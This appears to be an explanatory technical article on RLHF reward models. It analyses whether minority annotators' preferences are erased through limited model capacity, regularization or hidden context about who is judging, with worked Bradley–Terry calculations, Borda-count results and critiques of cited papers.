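# Reward model capacity and the erasure of minority preferences

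## Reward models, capacity and what counts as erasing a preference

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's written response to a user's request, or prompt. Developers train the network on human comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the one they prefer. The scores then guide the training of a chatbot in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

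The people who supply comparisons often disagree. If most of them like long answers and some like short ones, the reward model often learns the majority's taste and predicts it for everyone. One explanation is that the model is too small, or its training restricts it too strongly to simple patterns, to learn both tastes, in which case a larger model would help. Another is that the model lacks something a larger model would also lack, such as information about who is judging. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be careful with terms that the literature uses loosely.

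### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person giving feedback preferred the second answer. Unlike this comparison, many have no right answer, and those are the ones where a minority can have something to lose.

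To build the network, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and put a small scoring head in its place. The language model turns the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, known as features. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

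$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The model's only output about the quality of the response is the single number $r$.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties these scores to people's choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

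$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives about 0.73, and a gap of two points gives about 0.88. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself.

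Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes the log loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

and it minimizes the mean over the whole dataset. Suppose the model puts response $a$ two points above $b$. A person who chose $a$ adds 0.13 to the total, and a person who chose $b$ adds 2.13. A model that scored the two equally would incur 0.69 either way. Since every comparison counts the same, ordinary average-loss training weights each group of people by its share of the data.

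*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns against reading much psychology into the formula, which does not imply that human values are literally a single number. The formula does make one strong assumption, because it has symbols for the prompt and the two responses but none for the judge. As Liu and colleagues point out, the model therefore treats all annotators as if they shared one preference mechanism.

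Once developers have the reward model, they use it to train a second model, the policy, which is the chatbot itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any preference the reward model has lost is also missing from this objective, and policy training can make the omission worse.

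### Capacity, regularization and underfitting

A reward model's capacity is the range of scoring functions it can represent. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur define capacity more generally as a model's ability to fit a wide variety of functions. In practice, capacity depends on several choices that developers make separately.

The most visible measure of a reward model's capacity is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts reward models between 350 million and 70 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one with 72 billion. But a parameter count can mislead, because developers do not always train all the parameters. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes "frozen backbone" training, in which only the last layer changes. With Llama-3.2-1B as the backbone,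 training sets 2,048 weights and leaves roughly a billion parameters unchanged. If the frozen features do not encode something the minority cares about, such as whether a reply assumes technical knowledge, no setting of those 2,048 weights can make the score reflect it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between training the last layer and training everything. As *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains, it freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

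$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than the width $d$. For $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the correction has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The rank caps how many independent directions the correction can have, so developers can vary capacity within one fixed network by changing the rank. They can also combine the methods. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) pairs an adapter of this kind with a fully trained scoring layer.

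Capacity also depends on how many scores a reward model outputs. Most output one, but ArmoRM, an open reward model, has 19 outputs for different objectives, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modeling, in which $K$ scoring heads share one backbone and each person has a set of $K$ weights for combining their scores. This design widens the range of scoring functions, but its personal weights also make the score depend on who is judging, so an improvement from it is weak evidence that capacity was the bottleneck.

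Regularization is anything in training that holds a model to simpler functions than it could represent. The best-known form is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Course notes from McGill University observe that this in effect shrinks the space of possible models. A large network under heavy weight decay can thus behave like a small one. Stopping early has a similar effect without any explicit penalty, and it is routine for reward models: Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training sample. (The term with $\tau$ in the policy objective also goes by the name of regularization. It restrains the policy and has no effect on what the reward model learns.)

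Underfitting means that a model misses a pattern present in the inputs and the data because of limited capacity or strong regularization. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the usual symptom as substantial error on the training data and about as much on new data. For preference data, this symptom is not enough to diagnose underfitting, because if two people label the same pair in opposite ways and the input does not distinguish them, some error remains however large the model is. Some papers call this underfitting too; *MiCRo* (2025), for instance, describes "systematic underfitting" when a single reward function has to cover a mixed population. The narrower meaning is the useful one here because it covers only failures that a larger or less regularized model could repair.

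### Reversed and flattened preferences

A minority preference is a consistent preference held by a smaller share of the people who supply comparisons. The people who hold it may or may not form a demographic group. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) models the minority as a fraction $\alpha < 0.5$ of the population with a shared preference vector that differs from the majority's. The paper acknowledges that real groups are less uniform.

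A reward model erases a minority preference when it predicts the majority's choice, or no preference, on comparisons where the minority consistently chooses otherwise. A setup from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows both failures. The majority wants film reviews with positive sentiment and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants concise reviews and hardly cares about sentiment. When the longer of two reviews is also the more positive, the majority picks it and the minority picks the shorter one, so a model that has learned only the majority's preferences ranks the two reviews in the opposite order from the minority. When two reviews are equally positive but differ in length, the same model gives them nearly equal scores, even though the minority prefers the shorter one.

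The usual measure treats these failures very unevenly. Group accuracy is the share of one group's held-out comparisons (those kept back from training) that the reward model orders as that group did. Suppose the minority picks the shorter review 90% of the time, and compare four models by the probability they give to that choice:

| Predicted probability of the shorter review | Group accuracy | Mean log loss for the minority |
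|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.52 (flattened) | 90% | 0.66 |
| 0.48 (flattened) | 10% | 0.73 |
| 0.20 (reversed) | 10% | 1.47 |

The two flattened models are almost identical, yet one gets perfect accuracy and the other scores as badly as a model that reverses the preference. Accuracy is therefore good at detecting reversal but poor at detecting flattening. Detecting flattening requires log loss or calibration error, the gap between the probabilities a model predicts and the frequencies observed.

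Whether erasure is a harm depends on what the minority's labels express. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons annotators disagree. Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" divide people by taste. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical than the other, suit readers with different backgrounds, which is closer to a need. A question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet divides people by moral view. They also list errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or weigh differently.

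A minority label can also be a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention and unclear guidelines among the causes, and a reward model that does not learn from misclicks is working as intended. A single dissenting label is not enough to distinguish a mistake from a real preference. Careless errors rarely follow the same pattern across many comparisons, which is why the definition requires a *consistent* preference. However, a group that misread the instructions in the same way would still meet this requirement.

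### Four causes and a test for capacity

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a classifier's error on a group into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from relevant variables that the inputs leave out. Bias comes from a model that is not flexible enough for the group, and regularization can add to it. Variance is the error that comes from learning on one limited sample of data. For reward models it makes sense to divide bias in two, because a small model and a heavy penalty call for different repairs. That leaves four possible causes of erasure:

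1. The input does not tell the model who is judging, so the same pair of responses can carry opposite labels with nothing to explain the difference.
2. The model cannot represent the difference, because no scoring function within its range fits both groups.
3. Training penalizes the model for representing the difference, and the penalty costs more than the better fit to a small group saves.
4. The minority supplied too few examples for training to separate its preference from chance.

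Only the second and third are underfitting. An extreme case of the fourth occurs before training starts. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) complain in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that many preference datasets merge several people's labels into one. If the labels are merged by majority vote, the outvoted label never reaches the model.

The test that isolates capacity is simple to state. Hold the data and the inputs fixed, enlarge the model, and see whether its accuracy on the minority's comparisons approaches that of a model trained on the minority alone. In symbols, watch the gap

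$$G(c) = A_{\text{alone}} - A_{\text{joint}}(c)$$

as the capacity $c$ of the joint model grows, where both accuracies refer to the same held-out minority comparisons. Say the minority-only model reaches 80% and a small joint model 55%. If a large joint model reaches 78%, capacity explains most of the gap. If it stalls at 57%, something else does.

The minority-only model is a natural baseline because it shows what a model can learn from the minority's labels without conflicting labels from others. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, makes a similar comparison. It treats a model trained on everyone's data as majority-oriented, then trains it further on the minority's data to get a specialized one. But the minority-only model has an advantage over the joint model because all its training data come from one group, so it doesn't have to infer who is judging. The joint model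 can match it only if the prompts or responses reveal the judge's group, or if one scoring function can fit both groups' preferences. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) proves that when two groups label similar inputs differently, a classifier without access to group membership can face a gap that neither more data nor a richer class of models will close. If a gap remains at large $c$, the first explanation to consider is therefore hidden context, meaning that the joint model lacks information about who is judging.

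The test can mislead when there are few examples, because the minority-only model may overfit, as Wang and colleagues warn of small groups generally. The resulting low $A_{\text{alone}}$ makes the joint model look better than it is. Regularization also needs to be handled separately, since a larger network under a strong penalty may gain little usable capacity. Switching to a bigger pretrained model usually changes the pretraining data too, so raising the adapter rank or unfreezing layers within a single network gives a cleaner comparison.

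The groups agree on many pairs, so averaging over all of them can make a serious loss for the minority look small. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) selects as training data only the minority's comparisons that a general reward model orders the other way. Similar filtering helps in testing, but the pairs should be selected by how the two groups chose. If they are selected by the small joint model's mistakes, a larger model will seem to improve on them partly by chance.

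## What a single score loses even when capacity is unlimited

A reward model that can represent every possible scoring function may still erase a minority preference, because its inputs don't include who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the model. Hidden context also arises when some annotators are told to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the data doesn't record which instruction each person had.

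### One pair and two opposed groups

Suppose that 80% of people always choose response $a$ over response $b$, and 20% always choose $b$. Write $d = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$ for the gap between the two scores. The expected log loss is

$$L(d) = -0.8\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d) - 0.8$. The minimum is therefore at $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points. More generally, if a minority of share $\alpha$ chooses $a$ with probability $p_{\text{min}}$ and the majority does so with probability $p_{\text{maj}}$, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the population average:

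$$\bar p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{maj}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{min}}$$

In the 80/20 case, the model gives every person an 80% chance of choosing $a$, which is perfectly calibrated for the population but wrong for each individual. The loss is 0.22 for each member of the majority and 1.61 for each member of the minority. The mean loss is 0.50, the lowest any model can reach without information about the judge. A model needs only one adjustable number to reach it, so a network with 70 billion parameters has no advantage here over a tiny one.

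Group accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores. Putting $a$ first is right for everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority, and putting $b$ first does the reverse. The problem remains when people are less consistent. If each group follows its own preference 90% of the time, the best prediction falls to 0.74, and the model orders 90% of the majority's comparisons correctly but only 10% of the minority's. Whenever two groups are exactly opposed, their accuracies add up to 100%. A model could reach 50% for both by matching each group's preference on half of the pairs, but training on average loss makes it match the larger group's preference on every pair.

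A model trained on the minority alone would reach 90% on these pairs, so the gap $G(c)$ between it and the joint model is 80 points at every capacity $c$.

### Many responses and the Borda count

A single set of scores can match the population average exactly on one pair of responses, but often can't when there are three or more. Suppose the majority gives short, medium and long reviews scores of 0, 2 and 4, while the minority gives them 4, 2 and 0. With an 80/20 split, people choose long over medium 73% of the time, medium over short 73% of the time, and long over short 79% of the time. A score gap of 0.99 reproduces each 73%, but the two gaps add up to imply 88% for long over short instead of 79%.

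*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also starts from the possibility that real comparisons may not follow a single-score model, and examines when such a model can capture the information in them. Which ranking does training produce when an exact fit is impossible?

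Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is the ranking by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, the Borda count of $a$ is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, and $p(a,a)$ is set to one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score $\hat u(a)$ for each response. It also allows a ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a \hat u(a)^2$, which pulls the scores towards zero.

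The proof fits in a few lines. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\lambda\,\hat u(a) + \sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c)$$

Adding one half to both sides turns the right-hand side into $|\mathcal{A}|\cdot\mathrm{BC}(a)$. The left-hand side becomes $h(\hat u(a))$, where

$$h(s) = \lambda s + \sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}}\sigma\big(s-\hat u(c)\big)$$

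The function $h$ is the same for every response and always increases with $s$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Neither more capacity nor a penalty on the scores can change the order in this setting. A single-score model already has maximum capacity when every response gets its own free score. The penalty enters only through $\lambda s$, and $h$ is increasing for every positive $\lambda$ (and for $\lambda = 0$ if the loss has a minimum). The penalty does change the size of the gaps. In the 80/20 example, $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the predicted probability of $a$ from 0.80 to 0.71. Weight decay, by contrast, can change the order because it acts on parameters that many responses share.

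In the best-known hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback, and some of the comparisons show whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most of the feedback favors other content, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose the information benefits a low-income student by 10 units and annoys everyone else by 1 unit. Including it then has an average benefit of $0.2\times 10 - 0.8\times 1 = 1.2$, but it wins only 20% of comparisons.

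The grant loses because comparisons record which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Each person adds to a response's Borda count only the share of responses they would rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't call this simply a defect, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. They also point out that the omission is harmless when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response, because the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit.

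In general, though, no algorithm can recover average benefit from such data. Suppose response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In another, the values are 1 and −3. Both populations split 50/50 on the comparison, although $b$ is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to a broad class of models in which people choose with some randomness. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) conclude in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that methods built on a single preference model may fail to satisfy users even on average.

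The majority has won in the examples so far, but a Borda ranking can also go against it. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. The Borda counts are 0.57 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$, so the reward model ranks $b$ first even though a majority prefers $a$ to each alternative.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) points out that this problem disappears when each pair has a single yes-or-no preference, because a response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest score. Where several people have labeled a pair, the paper proposes replacing their labels with the majority's choice. That would put $a$ first in the example, since its Borda count would rise to 0.83. But it would not help minorities. In the 80/20 case, the training target would go from 0.8 to 1, and the data would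 no longer show that anyone disagreed.

The choice of responses to compare can also change which one ranks highest. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups and three responses. One group scores the responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second ranks highest, but at 4% the first does, even with infinite data. The researchers work with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. Two reward models trained on different pools of responses can therefore treat a minority differently for reasons unrelated to model size.

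### MaxMin-RLHF's impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues try to put a lower bound on what a group loses. They assume a linear reward on frozen features, $r(x,y) = \langle\phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, with features $\psi$ and trained weights $\phi$. Let $\phi^*_u$ be the weights that describe group $u$ and $\phi^*$ the weights that describe the whole population. Their Lemma 1 is

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi^*_u\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

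Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's choices differ from other groups' choices. With two groups and one pair of responses, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities of choosing $a$. For an 80/20 split, the factor $1-\eta(u)$ is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, so the bound is four times as large for the minority.

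Theorem 1 carries this over to the policy. The alignment gap $\Delta_u$ is how much worse a policy trained on the pooled reward does, by group $u$'s own standard, than a policy trained for that group:

$$\Delta_u \ge \frac{(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi D^2 \beta^2}$$

The constant $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, $L_\pi$ is a smoothness constant, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features.

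Neither formula contains a term for capacity, such as the number of features, the number of parameters or the depth of the network. $D$ reflects the scale of the features and $\lambda_\psi$ reflects how redundant they are; if one feature duplicates another, $\lambda_\psi$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a gap. The proof assumes infinite data and weights that fit each group exactly. Underfitting cannot occur under these assumptions, so the results describe only what is lost by averaging over groups and cannot be used to predict what a larger model would do.

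The proof of Lemma 1 treats the population average as a Bradley–Terry model with weights $\phi^*$, which is generally false, as the short, medium and long reviews show. The proof of Theorem 1 omits a square. Inserting Lemma 1 should give $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$, so with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and a 20% minority, the factor is 0.058 instead of 0.24. A distance between weights also does not necessarily mean erasure. If one group picks $a$ 90% of the time and the other 60%, their weights differ, but a single ordering suits both.

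The paper's experiment is more informative. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, one that preferred answers an elementary school student could understand and one that preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. They trained a single reward model, built on the open 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B, and varied the ratio of the two groups in its training data. The last column below weights the two accuracies by each group's share of that data.

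| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean | Mean weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls by 28 points from the top row to the bottom, while the weighted mean hardly changes. A developer who tested only on data with the same mix as the training set would notice no problem at 10:1.

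Every row uses the same 7-billion-parameter model, so these numbers do not show a capacity effect. The table also has no model trained on the minority alone for comparison. The pattern fits hidden context fairly well. When the groups disagree on a pair, the best order flips as soon as one group outnumbers the other, and further imbalance changes the probabilities but not the order. In the table, 22 of the 28 points of lost accuracy occur between 1:1 and 2:1. The rest could come from the minority supplying fewer examples, or from chance. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which suggests about 250 test comparisons per group and a sampling error of roughly three points.

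If the groups disagreed on every pair, and the pairs contained no information about which group judged them, their accuracies would add up to 1. At a 1:1 ratio they add up to 1.37, so either the groups agree on a good share of the pairs (both might reject a muddled answer), or the pairs do contain some of that information.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, ran a smaller simulation that also leaves capacity untested. Their 60 simulated raters formed three equal groups, which favored concise, detailed or technical responses. A single model trained on all of them correctly ordered 56%, 41% and 40% of their comparisons, respectively. Training separate models for clusters of similar raters raised these figures to 64%, 69% and 73%. But splitting the data this way both supplies information about the rater and triples the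 number of parameters.

Averaging cannot fully explain the pooled model's result either. Its overall accuracy was 46.9%, while always predicting the more common choice on each pair would be right at least half the time. Part of the error must therefore come from underfitting, scarce data or an unlucky sample of test raters. The model was a logistic regression on frozen text features, trained on fewer than a thousand comparisons.

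### What pooled comparisons can identify

Even a very good algorithm would not find the groups inside pooled preference data, according to *Position*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes of a response and fits one Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons. The fitted weights are almost zero. The model's mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, about eight times as large. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the typical error is about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a group.

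With weights near zero, the model predicts close to 50/50 for everyone, which flattens preferences rather than reversing them. Opposed groups of about equal size would produce this result, whereas with an 80/20 split the weights would favor the majority's preferences. In a second simulation, the paper increases the difference between the groups, and the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32.

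From this *Position* argues that pooled pairs cannot identify the groups' shares and preferences, regardless of sample size. On a single pair, the claim is correct. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous votes leave open, and three very different populations can all produce an 80/20 vote:

- Everyone has the same mild preference and picks $a$ 80% of the time.
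- 80% of people always pick $a$ and 20% always pick $b$.
- 60% always pick $a$, and the other 40% have no preference and flip a coin because the form requires an answer.

An 80/20 vote for $a$ over $b$ can occur because everyone votes for $a$ 80% of the time, or because 80% of people always vote for $a$ and 20% always vote for $b$. Only the second case contains a minority preference that a model could erase. To measure the difference, Saravanan and colleagues code a vote for $a$ as +1 and a vote for $b$ as −1, and define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance between people's average votes. An 80/20 vote has a mean of 0.6 in both cases, but $\tau$ is 0 in the first and 0.64 in the second, and it can take any value in between for a mixture of the two.

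Asking the same person twice resolves much of this. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals $\tau/2$. In the first population both rates are 32%, so $\tau = 0$. In the second, different people still disagree 32% of the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau = 0.64$. In the third, letting people abstain reveals the coin-flippers. Training a larger network on the original anonymous votes provides neither kind of information.

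The claim in *Position* is too strong when comparisons cover many pairs. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is generically identifiable, meaning that the true parameters can be recovered in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. Comparisons among $n$ responses give $n(n-1)/2$ population averages, while two groups have $2(n-1)$ free scores and one unknown share. With five or more responses, the averages outnumber the unknowns, which makes the result plausible.

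But this depends on both groups following the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and real people may not. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) more cautiously argues that binary comparisons are insufficient and that developers should collect rankings of three or more responses. Even if developers recovered the groups, a model with one score per response would still have to put $a$ or $b$ first for everyone.

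### When the prompt reveals the group

One objection is that hidden context is rarely hidden completely. Users often write the prompts themselves, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) observes that a user's objectives influence both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this in their experiment with HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. The objective behind each comparison was supposed to be hidden context, but most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behavior, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. Reward models trained on both parts learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompts and applied the appropriate standard to each.

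To hide the objective properly, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models built on LLaMA-2-7B with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, and a model trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. For a model trained on the mixture, the figure was 25.1%. (The paper's own remedy is a model that outputs a range of scores for each response.)

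When a prompt gives information about who wrote it, the fixed minority share $\alpha$ in the earlier formula becomes a share $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. *MiCRo* models the population this way, as a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups whose weights vary with $x$. The best prediction is still an average, but over the people likely to have written that prompt.

Suppose the 20% minority prefers technical answers and uses specialist vocabulary in 60% of its prompts, while the majority does so in 5%. Among prompts with specialist vocabulary, the minority's share is

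$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6 + 0.8\times 0.05} = 75\%$$

The minority accounts for about 10% of cases where the vocabulary is absent. The best model therefore ranks the technical answer first when the vocabulary appears and the plain answer first otherwise. If the two groups' preferences are exactly opposed, this raises accuracy for the minority from 0% to 60% and lowers it for the majority from 100% to 95%.

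This is where capacity begins to matter, because the model has to represent an interaction between the prompt and the response. Imagine a small model whose score is a sum of separate terms, one for specialist vocabulary in the prompt and one for technicality in the response:

$$r(x,y) = w_1\,\text{vocabulary}(x) + w_2\,\text{technicality}(y)$$

When the model compares two responses to the same prompt, the first term is the same for both and cancels. Their order then depends only on the sign of $w_2$, which the majority determines. A model that can also represent the product of the two features can reverse the order when the vocabulary appears.

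The gain depends on prompts being correlated with preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* treats prompt type and objective as perfectly correlated in the original HH-RLHF data, then weakens that correlation step by step in its experiments until the prompt gives no information about the objective. A plain prompt from a minority user likewise gives no information about that user's preferences. In the example, 40% of the minority's prompts are plain, and no increase in capacity will help on those. On the other 60%, the outcome depends on whether the model can represent the interaction and whether training finds it.

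## How a model with too little capacity drops the smaller group

Suppose every prompt reveals which group its author belongs to. The reward model then has enough information to order both groups' comparisons correctly, and a large enough model could do so. A smaller model may only have the capacity to learn one group's preferences, and it will usually learn the majority's because training minimizes average loss.

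### Longer and shorter answers

Imagine that 90% of comparisons come from people who choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time. The other 10% come from people who choose the shorter one 80% of the time and who begin every prompt with "Quick question". Let $c(x)$ be 1 for prompts with this phrase and 0 for all others, and let $\ell(y)$ be 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. A model with enough capacity could use the score

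$$r(x,y) = w\,\ell(y) + v\,c(x)\,\ell(y)$$

The second term lets the value of length depend on the prompt. The loss is lowest at $w = 1.39$ and $v = -2.77$. These values give the longer answer a probability of 0.8 without the phrase and 0.2 with it.

A model without the second term has a single number, $w$, for everyone. Setting the derivative of the mean loss to zero gives

$$0.9\,\big(\sigma(w) - 0.8\big) + 0.1\,\big(\sigma(w) - 0.2\big) = 0$$

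so $\sigma(w) = 0.74$. At that point the prediction is off by 0.54 for the minority and by only 0.06 for the majority. The minority's error is nine times as large, but the majority supplies nine times as many comparisons, so the two sides balance.

| | Model without the second term | Model that uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "longer", majority's prompts | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "longer", minority's prompts | 0.74 | 0.20 |
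| Majority accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Minority accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 80% |

Accuracy on the minority's comparisons falls by sixty points, but overall accuracy falls by only six because the minority supplies a tenth of the comparisons. If the minority supplied 2%, the same loss would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points, which is about the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 comparisons.

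If the prompts did not contain the phrase, a joint model of any size would also predict 0.74 for everyone, so the predictions alone cannot show whether the model lacks capacity or information. The capacity test can distinguish the two. A model trained on the minority alone reaches 80%, so the gap $G(c)$ is 60 points for the small joint model and zero for the larger one. Without the phrase, the gap would be 60 points at every size.

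### Share times gain

The same reasoning applies to any model trained on average loss. If group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g$ of the comparisons and has mean loss $L_g(f)$ under model $f$, replacing $f$ with $f'$ lowers the overall loss by

$$L(f) - L(f') = \sum_g \pi_g\,\big[L_g(f) - L_g(f')\big]$$

Fitting a group's preferences lowers the average loss by the group's share of the data times the reduction in loss within that group. If a model has room for only one of two patterns, and each pattern helps a different group, learning the one with the larger product gives the lowest loss.

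Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for everyone and can learn the length preference of only one group. Learning it lowers that group's log loss from 0.69 to 0.50, an improvement of 0.19. Weighted by the group's share of the comparisons, the improvement is $0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.17$ for the majority and $0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.019$ for the minority. Learning the minority's preference would reduce the average loss more only if the improvement within the minority were more than nine times as large as the majority's. That is impossible here because no group's loss can fall by more than 0.69. Even a minority whose members always followed their own preference would have to supply about 22% of the comparisons for the model to reduce the average loss more by learning that preference.

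*What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) gives a synthetic example of a classifier with one adjustable threshold. The best threshold for group $a$ gives accuracies of 83% for $a$ and 55% for $b$, while the best threshold for $b$ gives 63% and 77%. Using $a$'s threshold instead of $b$'s raises accuracy by 20 points for $a$ and lowers it by 22 for $b$, so it gives the higher average accuracy when $a$ supplies more than about 52% of the examples.

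Real networks have to represent many patterns at once. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the dimensions of a network's internal representation as a limited capacity divided among input features, each of which can take up anything from zero to one full dimension. When the loss is at its minimum, giving slightly more capacity to any partly represented feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at that point, more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount. It gets no capacity if even the first small share would reduce the loss by less. In the paper's toy network, the most important features get their own dimensions and the least important are not represented at all.

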